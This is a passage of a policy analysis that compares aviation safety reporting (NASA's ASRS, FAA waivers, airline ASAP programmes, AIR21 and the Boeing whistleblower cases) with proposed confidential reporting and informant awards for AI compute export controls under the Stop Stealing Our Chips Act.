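The analysts keep a broad classification of every report but study only some in detail. They combine reports about the same event and may telephone the pilot with questions. They then delete names and other details that could identify anyone involved. NASA (2021) describes this as a case-by-case process that needs people with experience of flight operations. NASA returns the strip to the pilot with a date stamp, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. A version without the identifying details goes into a public database.

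The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous later. NASA can ask the reporter questions while it needs to, and afterwards has no name to disclose, even if a court or the FAA wanted one. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. But the FAA may find out about the pilot's mistake in another way, for instance from radar data. In that case it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

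- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of filing, so pilots have a strong reason to report promptly, before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything. They can file as many reports as they like, but the waiver doesn't remove a formal finding of violation from their record, and that finding can rule out another waiver for five years.

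The word "inadvertent" can also be hard to apply. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which a pilot's conduct was not deliberate, but the judge ruled that it was not inadvertent either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, upheld the ruling, and the pilot lost the benefit of the waiver. Someone who has been careless can't always know in advance whether their conduct will count as inadvertent.

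Reporting a crime through the system is riskier, because NASA passes such reports to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. It sends accident reports to the NTSB in the same way, and tells people not to submit either kind. A similar system for compute with the same rule would expose anyone who sent a tip about smuggled servers.

### How many people use it

NASA's reporting system received 9,881 reports in April 2026, according to its newsletter issue *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). It received about 400 a month when it began. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent half of the April reports. Mechanics sent 281, less than 3 per cent, even though anyone in aviation can use the system. This may be partly because mechanics have other places to report, but it also suggests that a form alone may not be enough to get data-centre technicians to report.

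Monthly report totals vary considerably. The trade publication AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 for 2025, but February 2026 brought only 8,846. NASA issued 52 alerts in April. Over the system's history, it has issued about 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. Most reports are useful, if at all, as part of a pattern that researchers can study later.

### The airlines' own programmes

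Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) with the FAA and, usually, a union. Employees report to the company, and a committee of one management representative, one union or workforce representative, and one FAA inspector reviews the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) says that the three must reach consensus, meaning a decision each can accept even if none of them prefers it. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

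Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee and makes no formal finding, and the company may not use the report to discipline them. The committee can require retraining, which should not appear in the employee's personnel file, but an employee who fails to complete it can lose the protection. If the report is the only way the FAA could have learned of the event, it does not matter how late the employee sent it.

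The committee rejects reports of intentional or reckless violations. It also rejects reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification. The FAA can use all of the content in these reports as evidence, and the company can use it for discipline. So an employee who is unsure whether a colleague's false entry was deliberate has reason to hesitate before reporting their own part in it.

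One employee's report can also lead to others. If it names a colleague who took part but did not report, the committee can invite them to file a report too. If the colleague refuses, the committee refers their possible violation to the FAA for investigation. Contractors can use the programme only if their own company has agreed to its terms, so an outside technician may be unable to report through it.

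The NASA paper raises several concerns about such company programmes. Employees may not be fully open, lawyers may worry about liability, and managers may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses the company or helps a competitor. If a company keeps what it learns to itself, others in the industry can repeat its mistake, as TWA repeated United's in 1974. Most airlines with these programmes send their reports to NASA.

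### The law against retaliation

An inspector whose manager tells them to sign for work that nobody did needs protection from retaliation rather than a waiver. The main US law for this is a section of AIR21, a statute from 2000. As amended, it forbids airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers from punishing an employee for telling the company or the federal government about a violation of aviation safety rules, but it does not mention telling the press.

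The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles complaints. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2026) says that employees must reasonably believe that somebody broke the rules, but they do not have to be right or name the rule. They can also refuse work that they reasonably believe would make them break a safety rule. AIR21 can protect an employee who deliberately broke the rules on the company's instructions, but not one who did so on their own initiative. A similar provision for compute would help a clerk whose manager told them to invent a customer for a licence application.

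The employee must complain to OSHA within 90 days of the retaliation, whereas New York allows two years. They must show that their report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it affected the employer's decision in any way. The employer must then meet the same demanding standard of proof as a developer under SB 53. S. 1792, the Senate's AI whistleblower bill, borrows these rules.

OSHA's text of the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* gives the agency 60 days to investigate. If it finds for the employee, it can order the company to reinstate them with back pay, compensate them for other harm, and cover their legal costs. Either side can ask for a full hearing before an administrative judge, but a reinstatement order normally takes effect in the meantime. Appeals go to a review board in the Labor Department and then to a federal appeals court.

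If the Department takes years, however, the employee cannot move the case to federal court, an option that S. 1792 would give AI workers. AIR21 also offers no award, and filing a complaint gives the employee no special status at work. The FAA warns in *What is the AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program?* that the program's protection begins only after the company has retaliated.

People who want to stay anonymous can use the FAA's hotline. An AIR21 complaint needs a name, according to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*, though the FAA says it will keep that name from the company. Anonymity can make it harder to win a later claim that a demotion was retaliation, because OSHA has to find that the employer knew or suspected who made the report.

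### What went wrong at Boeing

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. The Senate Commerce Committee began investigating within weeks of the second crash. More than 50 whistleblowers came forward, according to the committee's announcement, *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report*. The committee's December 2020 report criticised the FAA's oversight and found that the failures were often accompanied by retaliation against people who reported safety violations, according to AIN's *Senate Report Blasts FAA and Boeing Over Max Recertification* (2020).

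A year later the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff published the accounts of seven named whistleblowers in the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). The report describes engineers at both Boeing and the FAA whose managers ignored their warnings. One FAA engineer warned that the lithium-ion battery on the Boeing 787 could cause a catastrophic fire because it had no fireproof enclosure. The FAA approved the aircraft, then grounded it after battery fires. Before the 787 could fly again, Boeing had to add a steel box around the battery, much as the engineer had proposed.

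Party staff compiled these accounts, and some rest mainly on the whistleblowers' own word. But the fires and the grounding of the 787 are documented, and in that case the warning had reached the right agency, the FAA, before anything went wrong. The FAA needed managers who would act on what their own engineers told them, and a better reporting form or a larger reward would not have helped.

The FAA was also short of staff. It lets some Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on its behalf, and in early 2021 its Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical managers to oversee about 1,500 of them. Those employees depended on Boeing for pay and promotion while deciding whether its aircraft met the FAA's standards.

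Congress responded in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which rewrote AIR21's list of employers to cover aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers directly. Some of these companies' employees could probably use AIR21 before then, because it already applied to contractors that did safety-related work for airlines.

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, had tried to do so in 2017, when he complained that the company had retaliated against him for raising safety problems. Boeing told Fortune (2024) that OSHA had concluded in 2020 that the company did not violate his rights, and that Boeing engineers had found that the problems did not affect safety. Barnett pursued the case, but died in March 2024, while he was giving evidence in it. The coroner ruled his death a suicide. His family sued Boeing for wrongful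 death, and the company agreed to pay at least $50,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025).

The settlement does not establish whether Boeing retaliated. But even if OSHA was right, a process meant to begin with a 60-day investigation had lasted seven years, and few people who watched that would feel encouraged to use it.

The 2020 reform also did not quickly restore trust inside Boeing. It required a panel of experts to review the company's safety culture, and the panel held more than 250 interviews. In a February 2024 report published by the FAA, the panel said that employees doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. To make interference harder, Boeing had reorganised the unit that does checks on the FAA's behalf. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that managers could still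 punish people in the unit through their salaries or the order of temporary layoffs, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, in its response to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

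In May 2024 Congress also gave the FAA power to fine companies that retaliate. Schweller (2024), in *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the Act left out two changes whistleblower advocates wanted, a right to take the case to federal court and a programme of awards. Schweller writes for a news site that supports awards. Car-industry whistleblowers, by contrast, can receive awards. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator awarded $24 million to a person who reported engine defects at Hyundai and Kia.

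### Does confidential reporting make flying safer?

The best evidence comes from individual hazards that somebody fixed after an alert. In another case from 2023, NASA passed on a report about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait to land. The FAA found that its controllers' chart showed a different direction from the pilots' chart, and began correcting it. Such a discrepancy could cause a collision, and the people using the charts were probably the best placed to notice it early.

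NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. This is NASA's account of its own programme, and others worked on the same changes. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

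The overall safety record doesn't show how much the reporting system has improved safety. According to FAA figures that the Senate staff cite, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years before 2018. But aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period, and the reporting system was already two decades old when that period began. Because the system covers the whole country, researchers also lack a comparable group of US pilots who could not use it. The system very probably helps the FAA and airlines find hazards, but nobody knows how many lives it has saved.

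The number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. People choose what to report, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify their accounts. Air traffic controllers sent NASA 1,689 reports directly in 2006 but only 56 in 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. By then they had a new joint programme of their own, which collected 7,826 reports in 2011.

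Operators of private and charter aircraft had the same problem in 2025. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), published by the ACSF, a safety organisation for these operators, shows that reports to its joint programme fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The review suggests that the weather, safer flying or better training might explain the fall, but that people may also have been reporting less of what happened. If a cloud provider's reports about customer checks fell from one year to the next, a regulator would likewise be unsure whether there were fewer problems or people were reporting fewer of them.

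The larger limitation for compute is that these systems catch few deliberate breaches. People who break the rules on purpose have no reason to confess, since the waiver does not cover them. A colleague who knows about a deliberate breach would do better to use the hotline. In the best-known chip cases, prosecutors allege deliberate schemes involving replica servers and false customers. A confidential system for honest mistakes would probably not have caught any of them.

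### Honest mistakes under compute rules

Such a system could still be useful, because compute rules are new and complicated and BIS can fine companies for many unintentional violations. Suppose a cloud provider rents 440 H100 chips to a Chinese-owned customer at each of two sites. Each chip counts for about 16,000 units of total processing performance, so each site provides about 7 million units, below the limit of 12 million in the November 2026 rule. But if the sites share work and data, BIS adds them together, for a total of about 14 million, and the exporter or operator may need a licence that nobody has applied for.

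A developer could make a similar mistake about a training run. One team records 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the original run, and another uses 1.1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning several months later. Neither figure reaches California's threshold of 10^26, but the law counts both, and the total is 1.03 × 10^26. The engineer who spots this could help other developers by explaining how it happened. At present the company's lawyers would probably advise saying nothing in public, and a competitor might then make the same error.

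The most useful reports might be about near misses, in which nobody broke a rule. If a customer check clears a shell company but a salesperson happens to recognise its Chinese parent before the rental starts, there is nothing to punish. Other providers would still want to know how the shell company got through. The table shows where people might report different discoveries.

| What an employee finds | Suitable route |
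|---|---|
| A customer check missed a Chinese parent, but a colleague noticed before the rental began | Confidential near-miss report to a neutral body |
| A provider counted two linked sites separately and exceeded the limit by mistake | Confidential report by the employee; disclosure to BIS by the company |
| A developer left reinforcement learning out of its total by mistake | Confidential report by the employee; correction by the company |
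| A manager orders staff to record a shell company as the customer | Report to BIS, with protection against retaliation |
| Replicas stand where the licensed servers should be | Report to BIS, with protection against retaliation |

The FAA's waiver would not transfer easily to cloud computing, however. Pilots hold personal licences that the FAA can suspend, so a promise not to suspend them is a strong reason to report. A cloud engineer usually has no such licence, and the company would normally pay the fine for a mistake. The engineer is more likely to fear a bad performance review or dismissal, so the airline programmes' ban on company discipline is the better model.

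The company would also need some protection, because an engineer's written report could prove what the company knew. Unless regulators promise not to use such reports, managers have a reason to discourage them. That promise would have to exclude deliberate breaches, as it does in aviation, or a smuggler could report the scheme as an oversight.

The choice of an agency to fill NASA's role is less obvious. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has technical staff who work on AI and does not enforce export controls. But NIST and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so NIST is less independent of the regulator than NASA is of the FAA. NIST would also find it harder to disguise who sent a report. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from a very large industry, while only a few developers train models near 10^26 FLOP, so even a vague description might identify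 the company.

### Confessing to BIS

Companies can already report their own possible violations to BIS through a formal process called voluntary self-disclosure. The company sends a first notice soon after it discovers a possible violation, and for a serious matter it then has 180 days to provide a full account with documents. In return, BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting point for calculating a fine. Since September 2024, the guidelines have also treated deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. A company can combine several minor or technical violations in one short report, and BIS aims to settle these quickly, often with no more than a warning letter.

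The FAA is more generous to companies. If an airline finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes the cause, the FAA's policy is not to seek a civil penalty. BIS has some reason to be stricter about diverted chips, since an airline can repair an aircraft or retrain a crew, but an exporter may never get the chips back. A provider that miscounts a data centre is more like the airline, because it can correct the mistake.

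Self-disclosure does not replace reports from employees. Managers and lawyers decide whether to disclose, so an engineer who finds a mistake has no say, and the process does not protect them. Self-disclosure also teaches other companies little, because BIS publishes the cases that end in penalties but not those that end in a private warning letter.

The two routes could also conflict. To earn credit from BIS, a company generally has to disclose a violation before the government learns of it from someone else. If an engineer's confidential report reached BIS first, the company could lose the credit, and managers would have another reason to discourage reporting. The FAA can accept an airline's disclosure even if the agency first learned of the violation from an employee's report to the joint programme, and BIS could adopt the same exception.

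### Proposals to copy aviation for AI

NASA lists railways, health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the fields that have adopted similar systems. Several people have also proposed borrowing from aviation for AI. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) cites aviation's records of past failures as the model for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The database relies largely on news stories, so it seldom contains anything only an insider would know.

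*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on reporting systems in several industries, including transport. It recommended combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public. A confidential route for a cloud provider's staff would fit under voluntary reporting.

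Both proposals concern harm from AI systems rather than breaches of compute rules. A customer check that nearly failed harms nobody and involves no malfunctioning model, so people would probably not report it to a system for AI incidents. The form would need a specific question about such errors, and the people reading the reports would need to understand export law as thoroughly as NASA's analysts understand flying.

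## What would the US bill to reward export-control informants change?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would address deliberate breaches of export controls with a whistleblower program modeled on finance rather than aviation. It would let BIS pay informants a share of the fines their reports lead to, much as the SEC does. Senators Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026.

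The Act would allow an insider to receive an award even when BIS alone imposed the fine, which FinCEN's money-laundering programme does not. It would also give people who report export violations to BIS a federal right to sue an employer who retaliates. At present they mostly depend on state law.

### Where the bill stands

According to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House received the Senate's bill on 21 May 2026 and held it "at the desk". This means that members can vote on it without first sending it to a committee. The House also has its own version, H.R. 6322, from Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The full House had not voted on either bill by June.

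That month Kean also proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Negotiators released the final text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, the text includes three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

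As of 9 December 2026, the whistleblower act is not law, and it is unconfirmed whether the defence bill includes it. News summaries of the defence bill do not mention the act, which suggests that the negotiators left it out. But the summaries may have overlooked it. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, the last of which is a miscellany called "Other Matters". The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary written with AI tools. If Congress does not pass the whistleblower act, either on its own or as part of the defence bill, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors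 will have to reintroduce it.

### Which breaches and which people the Act covers

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed, covers breaches of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and of any regulation, order or licence issued under it. It therefore applies to every product under those controls, not only chips. It would cover diverted servers and licence applications that name invented end users. It should also cover a cloud provider that serves a Chinese-owned company without the licence that the November 2026 rule on remote access requires.

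The Act does not cover undeclared training runs, because hiding one does not breach export controls. An engineer who reported such a run to BIS would get no award unless the developer had also obtained or used the chips unlawfully. The same applies to a researcher who reports that a company has misdescribed its safety framework.

People of any nationality can qualify as whistleblowers, including the salesperson in Malaysia, who is largely left out under current US law. The Act excludes federal employees who report as part of their duties. It also excludes individuals on three government blacklists: the Treasury's sanctions list, BIS's list of people it has barred from exporting, and the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain goods. The blacklist exclusions apply only to those named, not to everyone who works for a listed company, so an engineer at Huawei could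 in principle claim an award for exposing the front companies that ordered chip dies from TSMC.

As in the SEC's program, informants must provide original information voluntarily. An outsider who pieced together a smuggling route from customs records might qualify, but someone who only forwarded a newspaper article would not.

### From report to award

The Act would require the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees BIS, to open a secure online portal within 120 days of the bill becoming law. People could use it to report shipments that are about to leave or have already left. They could also report anonymously, with or without a lawyer. The SEC requires a lawyer for anonymous tips, so a warehouse worker would find it easier to report to BIS, but BIS could require the person's name before paying an award.

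BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation, which it would have to finish within "a reasonable amount of time". It would have to update the reporter at least every 90 days, but it could leave out anything that might compromise the investigation, including whether one exists. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, an announcement from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, gives the update interval as 30 days, but that figure comes from the 2025 draft.

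BIS could pay an award only if the informant submitted the information under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie could be a crime. An honest mistake would not be a crime, and a technician could protect themselves by separating what they saw from what they suspect. The Act does not explain how an informant could make a statement under penalty of perjury while staying anonymous. BIS could copy the SEC, whose anonymous informants sign a declaration that their lawyer keeps, but then anyone who wanted both anonymity and an award would need a lawyer.

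BIS staff would have to keep the informant's identity secret, with some exceptions. A company could learn it if the government had to disclose evidence to a defendant in a public proceeding, and BIS could share it with other agencies, including foreign police.

If the report leads to a fine, the award is between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects. The Secretary chooses the percentage according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Two people who report jointly split the award equally.

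### How large an award could be

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The table applies the award formula to a diverted shipment worth $100 million and, for comparison, to a minor violation.

| Case | Fine collected | Award at 10 to 30 per cent |
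|---|---|---|
| BIS imposes the maximum on the $100 million shipment and collects it all | $200 million | $20 million to $60 million |
| BIS settles for half the maximum | $100 million | $10 million to $30 million |
| BIS imposes the maximum, but the small reseller responsible can pay only $5 million | $5 million | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| BIS fines a company $374,000 for one minor violation | $374,000 | $37,400 to $112,200 |

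An informant could earn 40 times as much for reporting the same shipment if the company responsible can pay the whole fine. An employee of a large American server maker would therefore have a much stronger financial reason to report than an employee of a reseller in Malaysia, even though the reseller's employee may have better evidence. Collecting fines from foreign companies is a separate difficulty.

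Awards near the top of the table are realistic when the company is large. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252.5 million settlement with the chipmaking-equipment company Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The law firm Fenwick puts the value of the 56 shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC at about $126 million, so the penalty was about twice that value, the legal maximum. If an informant had prompted that case under the Act, the award would have been between about $25 million and $76 million.

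BIS doesn't always collect the full fine it announces, and an informant would get no share of any part it suspends. In 2025 it fined Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, $95 million, and the Justice Department fined the company $118 million. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that both agencies suspended part of their fines, which reduced the combined penalty to a little over $140 million.

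The maximum fine and award are harder to estimate for breaches of the remote-access rule, because it is unclear which transaction counts. Suppose a provider rents 1,000 chips, which cost $30 million in total, to a forbidden customer for $15 million. If the transaction is the supply of the chips, the maximum fine is $60 million and the largest award is $18 million. If it is the rental, they are $30 million and $9 million. The rule does not treat the rental itself as an export, which favours the higher figures, but an informant could not count on them.

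Awards may grow if Congress raises the limits on fines. BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, has called the current limits insufficient. On the day it approved the whistleblower bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a separate bill to raise the limits.

### How the versions differ

Congress has considered several versions of the Act, and some descriptions mix them up. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), as Rounds introduced it, with the text that passed and with the original House bill, which Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) reproduces. The House committee amended its bill before approving it, so some details in the last column may be out of date.

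| Provision | Senate, introduced April 2025 | Senate, passed May 2026 | House, introduced November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine for an award | None | None | More than $1 million |
| Payment of awards | Secretary "may" pay | Secretary "may" pay | Secretary "shall" pay |
| Updates to the reporter | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | After 60 days, then every 180 |
| Time limit for investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | "Reasonable" time | "Reasonable" time |
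| Perjury condition for awards | No | Yes | No |
| Awards from related federal cases | No | No | At the Secretary's discretion |
| Express protection for people who report only to their employer | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on impeding reports to Commerce | No | No | Yes |

Neither Senate version sets a minimum fine for an award. IAPS says awards require penalties above $1 million, but only the House bill has that threshold. With no minimum, an employee could report a modest breach without guessing whether the fine would be large enough to qualify. However, BIS would also have to process claims for awards too small to persuade many people to risk their jobs.

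The word "may" in the Senate text could matter more, because it lets the Secretary decide not to pay an award. The 10 per cent minimum applies only if the Secretary chooses to pay, whereas the SEC must pay an eligible informant at least 10 per cent. The text also gives a disappointed informant no express right of appeal, while the SEC's informants can go to a federal court. Lawyers who work for a share of the award would have to consider the risk of not being paid when deciding which clients to accept. An employee at a company with connections in the Commerce Department would have to consider it too. The department reportedly halted its investigation of Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened.

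A ban on impeding reports would be useful for the same reasons the SEC adopted one. The Senate text prohibits retaliation but does not mention promises not to contact BIS, so a company that made departing staff promise this would not clearly breach it. The House bill would forbid such promises.

### Compliance staff and the 120-day wait

The Senate text could deny awards to the people who check a cloud provider's customers, who may be the only ones who know that a shell company has a Chinese parent. It excludes information that someone obtained as a director or officer handling reports of legal violations, as an employee of "an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits", or through certain accounting work. The phrase "an entity" might mean only an outside firm or might include the company's own compliance department, and a cautious employee would assume that it covers both.

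The SEC has a similar exclusion, because finding violations is already these people's job. That reasoning is weaker when managers overrule them, so the Act allows three exceptions.

Compliance staff can claim an award if they reasonably believe that telling the Secretary is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". This condition suits investor fraud better than chip diversion, because everyone in a smuggling chain may make money while the damage is to national security.

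Staff can also claim if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a buyer set out replica servers for inspectors. Someone who had known of such a display might have qualified if the company itself was involved. An executive who only argues for lifting a hold on a shipment may not be obstructing an investigation.

Otherwise, they must report internally, to a supervisor or to the company's chief lawyer, chief compliance officer or audit committee, and wait 120 days. For example, a compliance officer who had warned a supervisor in late April 2025, when the $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly began moving to China, would have had to wait until late August, long after the chips had gone.

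The bill is unclear about whether the 120 days must pass before the employee writes to BIS or only before BIS pays the award. If only the award has to wait, a compliance officer could warn a supervisor and BIS on the same day and still be paid eventually. BIS could settle this in its rules, and its choice could determine whether it learns about a shipment in time to stop it.

Waiting also puts the award at risk. Information counts as original only if the Secretary does not know it "from any other source". If the company discloses the breach to BIS on day 90, or a colleague sends a tip, the compliance officer who first reported it internally may get nothing. The SEC avoids this by treating a whistleblower's later tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. The House bill partly fixes the problem with an exception for informants who were the original source of what the Secretary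 learned from others.

### Employees who tell only their employer

An employee who suffers retaliation could sue in federal court. If they won, they would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. An engineer on $200,000 a year who had been out of work for 18 months would receive $600,000 in back pay before interest. The time limit for suing would generally be six years, and never more than ten. Someone who knowingly gave BIS false information would have no protection.

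The Act forbids employers to punish a whistleblower for "reporting violations to the employer", but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary. Dodd-Frank has the same structure, so a court would probably read the Senate text as the Supreme Court read Dodd-Frank in *Digital Realty*. Under that reading, an engineer who was fired after telling a manager about a suspicious customer but before writing to BIS would have no claim under the Act.

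To earn an award, most compliance staff would have to report internally and then wait 120 days. If they didn't contact BIS during that time, the Act wouldn't protect them when their managers were most likely to retaliate. Some could rely on state laws such as California's section 1102.5, which covers reports to a manager. The House bill would protect people who report internally, whether or not they have contacted the Commerce Department, and adding one sentence to the Senate bill could do the same.

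### Chips that BIS seizes before they leave

Another flaw is that an informant whose tip helps the government catch chips in time would get no award unless there is also a fine. The programme's stated purpose is to reward information that leads to a fine or to the forfeiture of property, meaning the government takes ownership of it. Senators added forfeitures to the 2025 draft but left the award section unchanged, so it pays only when there is a fine and calculates the award only from that fine.

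Suppose a freight worker reports that servers worth $50 million are about to leave Los Angeles for China. BIS seizes the servers, but the exporter is a shell company with no money, so BIS collects no fine and the worker gets no award. If the exporter had been solvent and the worker had waited until the sale was complete, the award might have been as much as $30 million. BIS can also fine an attempted export, so a report made before the shipment leaves would sometimes earn an award. But the formula pays least for some of the most valuable reports, those that stop chips before they leave. The House bill has much the same gap. Congress could close it by counting the proceeds of a forfeiture as part of the fine.

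### The case for paying informants

Grunewald argues that insiders can provide the evidence BIS most lacks. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil ones unless it can show that a company acted knowingly. Customs records and chip counts rarely prove what a manager knew, but an employee may have an email in which the manager discussed the real customer.

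The other main argument for rewards is that they could prompt earlier reports. Grunewald estimates that an employee who had exposed TSMC's production for Huawei when only half the chips had been made could have received more than $150 million. The larger benefit to the government would have been stopping production of the other half. The estimate assumes a fine of about $500 million for the first half and the maximum award, so it shows how large the incentive could be rather than what an informant should expect.

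Besides IAPS, where Grunewald works, analysts at two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and American Compass, have recommended a programme of this kind. The US-China Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended one in its 2025 annual report. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supported the House bill before the committee vote. The support is broad, but most of these organisations also favour strict controls on China. The main evidence that rewards work still comes from securities fraud.

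Grunewald also considers letting informants sue violators themselves, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. This would make informants less dependent on BIS's willingness to act. Private suits produced about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the False Claims Act in 2022. But in 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled such suits unconstitutional, and the case was on appeal when Grunewald wrote in June 2025. A private lawsuit about chips might also expose intelligence or trade secrets that BIS could more easily keep confidential. The Senate bill avoids the constitutional dispute by leaving enforcement to the government.

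### Can BIS afford the programme?

The Act would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund, financed by fines, to pay for awards and the handling of reports. Grunewald and IAPS argue that BIS already collects enough to pay for the programme before it leads to any new fines. IAPS puts median annual export penalties since fiscal 2011, civil and criminal combined, at $29 million, with a range from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion. Grunewald's median, which goes back to 1996, is $13 million after adjusting for inflation. Both expect the fund to grow within a year or two.

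The Act's wording undermines this reply. In all three versions, the fund receives fines only from cases that began because of a whistleblower's original information or depended on it. The $252.5 million from Applied Materials would have gone into the fund only if a whistleblower had contributed in that way, so most of the penalties already being collected would not help to start the programme.

The Act requires BIS to cover the early costs from its existing budget, which rose by 23 per cent from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in 2026. If the portal and its staff cost $5 million a year, they would take about 2 per cent of the 2026 budget. BIS could probably afford that, but it would have to take the money from other work, possibly for several years, until the first reports led to fines.

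The Senate bill would also make it hard to build up reserves for years when little money comes in. At the end of each year, the fund would keep only the estimated cost of outstanding awards, and the rest would go to the Treasury. Because a few large cases account for most of the total, the fund could receive $100 million one year and almost nothing the next. The House bill would let the fund keep at least $100 million.

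### Staff and incentives at BIS

More reports are of little use if nobody has time to investigate them. IAPS answers that insiders would bring BIS better leads, with documents and context, and that the larger budget and the fund could pay for more investigators. The claim about better leads is plausible for a report that contains a purchase order and the real buyer's name, but less so for vague suspicions, which BIS would also have to assess within 60 days. If BIS received 1,000 reports a year and took the full 60 days over each, about 160 would be awaiting a decision at any time.

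The Act could make this worse by requiring a formal investigation of every credible report, however small the breach. BIS would have to investigate a credible tip about a $20,000 laboratory instrument as well as one about a container of Nvidia servers, although it could rank the investigations once it had opened them. The House committee has approved other bills that might help, including one to station more export control officers abroad and one to make it easier for BIS to hire experts.

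BIS would also have to persuade people to use the portal, and the Act requires it to write a publicity plan and pay for it from its ordinary budget. IAPS thinks BIS is well placed to do this because it has long experience of talking to exporters and freight companies. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen.

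Another objection is that BIS might pursue unjust fines to raise money. The Act lets BIS spend the rest of the year's fund on export enforcement in general once it has paid all outstanding awards. IAPS accepts that this creates a bad incentive and recommends restricting the fund to awards and the programme's core costs. The Senate did not adopt that restriction. The year-end transfer to the Treasury limits how much BIS can accumulate, but it also gives officials a reason to spend quickly.

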